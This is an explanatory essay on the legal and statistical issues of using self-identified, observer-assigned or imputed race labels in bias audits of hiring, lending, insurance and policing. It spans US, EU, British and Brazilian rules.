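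Small changes to the form can change which labels people choose. OMB's advisers wanted to add a sentence telling people that they could report more than one group, but OMB left it out because fewer people reported multiple groups when tests included it. About half of the Afro-Latino people interviewed who had earlier chosen both "Black" and "Hispanic" chose only "Hispanic" on the combined question. A large Census Bureau test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. Even so, an audit that compares Black applicants' results before and after a company adopts the new form may be comparing partly different groups of people.

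Most people who commented on the use of observers and other stand-ins leaned towards banning it. Some replied that observation measures something different from self-identification and can help detect discrimination based on perceived race. OMB kept observation only as a fallback. An agency that follows the directive will therefore usually have an observer's label only for people who gave no answer, so it can't compare that label with the one the same person chose.

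### Delays and the 2030 census

The 2024 standard is still officially in effect, but the government has delayed its implementation. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for agencies' action plans from September 2025 to March 2026, and OMB (2026) moved it again to March 28, 2027. Agencies have until September 28, 2029, to convert their existing forms, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported that the Bureau would use the 1997 standard for its large annual survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027.

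Supporters of the new standard cite more than a decade of testing. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, calls the directive an apparatus for classifying citizens by race and links it to racial hiring targets and racially drawn electoral districts. That objection also applies to the 1997 standard, so it supports collecting less race data rather than returning to the older form.

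In September 2026, the administration proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*). The proposal would also exclude millions of US residents from the count (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Grossi (2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*) summarised the objections of Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*. Birth, death and disease rates for each racial group depend on census counts, and most government and private surveys use the census as a benchmark.

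Imputation would also get worse, because BISG needs the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. An auditor in 2035 might have to choose between neighbourhood figures from 2020 and less detailed survey estimates.

### Employer reports

Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. The original instructions discouraged employers from asking workers their race and told them to judge by looking. Employers could place a worker in the minority group to which the worker appeared to belong or was "regarded in the community as belonging". In 2005 the EEOC made self-identification the preferred method.

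The EEOC's *Reporting by Race or Ethnicity*, a fact sheet for the 2023 reports, tells employers to invite workers to state their race and to explain to them that answering is voluntary. If a worker declines, the employer may use employment records or an observer's judgement. The resulting data can therefore mix self-identified race with race assigned by others.

The report also puts all non-Hispanic people of two or more races in a single category, which matters most for small groups. KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024) found that 81% of American Indian and Alaska Native people identified with more than one racial or ethnic group, compared with 18% of Black people. An employer that follows the form will therefore count most Native American workers in another category.

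On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports and the recordkeeping rules tied to them. EEOC (2026) gives several reasons:

- Making employers classify workers by race is itself a racial classification. The Constitution allows one only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the reports cover employers whom nobody has accused of discrimination.
- The categories are arbitrary. In 1973 and 1974, the instructions for two of the reports put people with origins in the Indian subcontinent or Southeast Asia in the white category.
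- Employers may discriminate in order to improve their figures, or wrongly assume that balanced figures prove they have obeyed the law.
- The reports cost employers and the agency more than they are worth.

Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights organisations say the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The public would also know less about who holds top jobs (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

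The EEOC is right that its categories have changed for reasons unrelated to discrimination. But its complaint that "Asian" hides differences between Koreans and Indians is a reason to collect more detail, as the 2024 standard does. The EEOC also plans to rely on records it requests during investigations, which works only if employers have kept them. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that separate recordkeeping rules on employee selection would remain.

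For an audit of a hiring system, the direct loss would be modest. The reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection-rate ratio from them. The indirect loss could be larger, because the reports give employers a reason to ask about race at all.

### The four-fifths rule

The separate rules that DirectEmployers mentions are the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

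The four-fifths rule is a guide for enforcement rather than a legal limit. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. Courts do not have to follow the rule and often look at statistical significance instead.

Suppose one employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 4,500 of 10,000 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, but a difference of that size would almost never arise by chance. Another employer selects 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.60, which fails, but chance could easily explain it.

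### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and selection-rate ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

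The city's guidance does not allow auditors to impute race. Auditors leave people with no recorded race out of the ratios, but the summary must state how many there were.

This can hide a disparity, as an invented example shows. Half of a company's 1,000 applicants state their race:

| | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their race | 200/400 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| Did not state their race | 200/400 = 50% | 25/100 = 25% | 0.50 |
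| Everyone | 400/800 = 50% | 70/200 = 35% | 0.70 |

The published ratio would be 0.90, with a note that the race of 500 applicants was unknown. A reader could not work out that the ratio for all applicants was 0.70.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied and may continue to use the tool, although the result could help an applicant who sues under other laws. The city takes its racial categories from the federal employer report. If the EEOC abolishes that report, the city may need to write its own list.

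### Mortgages and other lending

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and ethnicity. If someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender must record a judgement based on appearance or surname, and must warn applicants that it will do so. If someone declines online, by post or by telephone, the lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information.

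When an applicant declines to state their race, staff therefore assign a label if the person applies in a branch, but the field is left blank if they apply online. The data do show which labels were based on sight or surname, so an auditor can analyse them separately from applicants' own answers.

Xin and colleagues note that federal rules generally bar lenders from collecting data on applicants' race for most other credit, such as car loans and credit cards. One exception lets a lender ask as part of a voluntary test of its own compliance. The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but it leaves lenders and regulators to audit with imputed race.

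### Insurance

Insurance regulators have begun to accept imputed race openly. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Under draft testing rules for life insurers, a company would estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the formula that uses first name, surname and address, and then use regression to compare approvals and prices by race. A statistically significant gap in approval rates of at least five percentage points would lead to further tests of the variables behind it.

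New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) lets insurers use the data they have or infer race by accepted statistical methods. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a protected group should check whether it has a legitimate reason for the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

A fixed threshold works poorly with imputed labels, because random labelling errors shrink the measured gap. Suppose 90% of the people labelled white and 75% of those labelled Black identify that way. By the two-group formula given earlier, a true gap of 7 points would appear as 7 × (0.90 + 0.75 − 1), or about 4.6 points, which is too small to trigger further tests. Errors linked to neighbourhood can also exaggerate a gap, as Xin and colleagues found with car insurance premiums.

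### Federal policy on disparate impact

Many of these audits look for disparate impact, and US policy on it changed in 2025. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law or rule on the basis of disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the department examined whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional. The EEOC cited the order and the opinion in its proposal to end employer reports.

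Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. A worker who shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact can win unless the employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Workers can bring these cases themselves even if the EEOC does not. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

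Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

The administration mainly argues that almost every employment practice affects some group worse than others, so fear of lawsuits may lead employers to make decisions by race to even out their figures, which is illegal. The EEOC adds that an imbalance may have an innocent explanation and that Title VII guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes.

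Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that it covers barriers that nobody can prove were deliberate, and that an imbalance alone does not make an employer liable, since a job-related test can be lawful even if groups pass it at different rates. The administration's worry is most realistic for a company that treats 0.8 as a target and adjusts decisions by race to reach it. The worry is less convincing as a reason not to audit, because an audit can also lead a company to drop a requirement that does not predict performance.

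Companies would still need race labels even if disparate-impact enforcement ended. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally against deliberate discrimination. A company checking whether its system treats white applicants worse therefore needs to know which applicants are white.

### People whose race others get wrong

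American courts disagree on whether Title VII covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's race or origin. For example, an employer might reject an applicant who identifies as Black and Filipino because a manager believes the applicant is Hispanic. In *Butler v. Potter* (2004), a federal trial court in Tennessee held that Title VII protects only people who actually belong to the group in question. In *EEOC v. WC&M Enterprises* (2007), a federal appeals court allowed a claim by a man born in India whose co-workers had called him "Arab" and "Taliban". The court said it was enough that they had harassed him because of his origin, even if they had the wrong one in mind.

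California's employment law expressly protects people whom others perceive as belonging to a group. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers mistaken perceptions. In a related case, *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain of ethnic discrimination after an electricity company placed meters out of reach in the mostly Roma district of Bulgaria where she had her shop.

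If the law covers discrimination based on a mistaken perception of someone's race, an auditor can use the labels assigned by others to identify people with a possible claim. Under the narrower reading in *Butler*, the auditor would also need the labels people choose themselves, to find those who belonged to the group and whom the employer perceived as members.

### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but people must be free to refuse, so an audit that relies on consent will lack data on those who do. Imputing race from other data is unlikely to avoid the ban, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic also count as sensitive.

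The AI Act of 2024 added a narrow permission. Under Article 10(5), the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, may process racial data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the racial data, not share them with others, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

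The article does not specify whether the data should be self-identified or assigned by others. It also does not allow providers to make anyone answer. The requirement to delete the data protects people but makes it harder for a later auditor to repeat the analysis with another label.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The draft dropped the word "strictly" and extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. A companion proposal would add a GDPR exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training data despite efforts to remove them. Neither draft specifies which kind of race label to use, so the provider would still have to justify that choice.

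National practice may matter as much as EU law. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race, but could use objective facts such as place of birth. A French employer therefore has no official racial categories to copy and no census figures by race to compare with its applicants.

### British police records

When police in England and Wales search someone in the street, their statutory code requires them to record the person's self-defined ethnicity and, if different, the ethnicity the officer perceived. Police forces publish both in their open data. If the person declines to answer, the record still includes the officer's perception of their ethnicity.

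An analyst calculating searches per 1,000 Black residents needs self-defined ethnicity, because that is what the census records. To find out whether officers search people they see as Black on weaker grounds, the analyst needs the ethnicity the officer perceived.

The records do not require anyone to decide which label is right, but they have other weaknesses. An officer may record a perception after hearing the person's answer, which could make the labels agree more often than they should. The perception categories are also broader than the self-defined ones and include none for people of mixed ethnicity, so some disagreements come from the form rather than from how officers see people.

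### Brazil's appearance panels

Brazil reserves some university places and public jobs for Black candidates, a group that includes people who declare themselves *preto* (black) or *pardo*. A law of 2025 raised the share of federal jobs reserved for Black, indigenous and quilombola candidates from 20% to 30%. (Quilombolas belong to communities founded by people who escaped slavery.)

In Brazil, candidates for reserved places declare their own race, but the government introduced panels to check the declarations because some white candidates had claimed places. The Supreme Court approved such checks in 2017, provided that they respect candidates' dignity and right to be heard. Under federal rules issued in 2018, a panel of five people must judge only by the candidate's visible features, not by ancestry or earlier documents. If there is reasonable doubt about the candidate's appearance, the self-declaration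 stands. A rejected candidate can appeal to a second panel.

The case for the panels is the same matching argument that supports using ascribed race in an audit. If Brazilians discriminate mainly by appearance, a quota meant to counter that discrimination should help people who look Black to others. But a candidate near the boundary may fail in front of one panel and pass in front of another, even if they have always identified as *pardo* and the census counts them that way.

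The US federal standard avoids this conflict by barring agencies from using its categories to determine eligibility for federal programmes. In Brazil the label decides who gets a job, which gives candidates a reason to choose it strategically and the state a reason to check it. An auditor of Brazilian hiring should therefore keep both the declaration and the panel's decision. Using only the approved candidates would leave out people who call themselves Black but whom a panel rejected, and their hiring outcomes could show whether employers treat them more like white or Black candidates.
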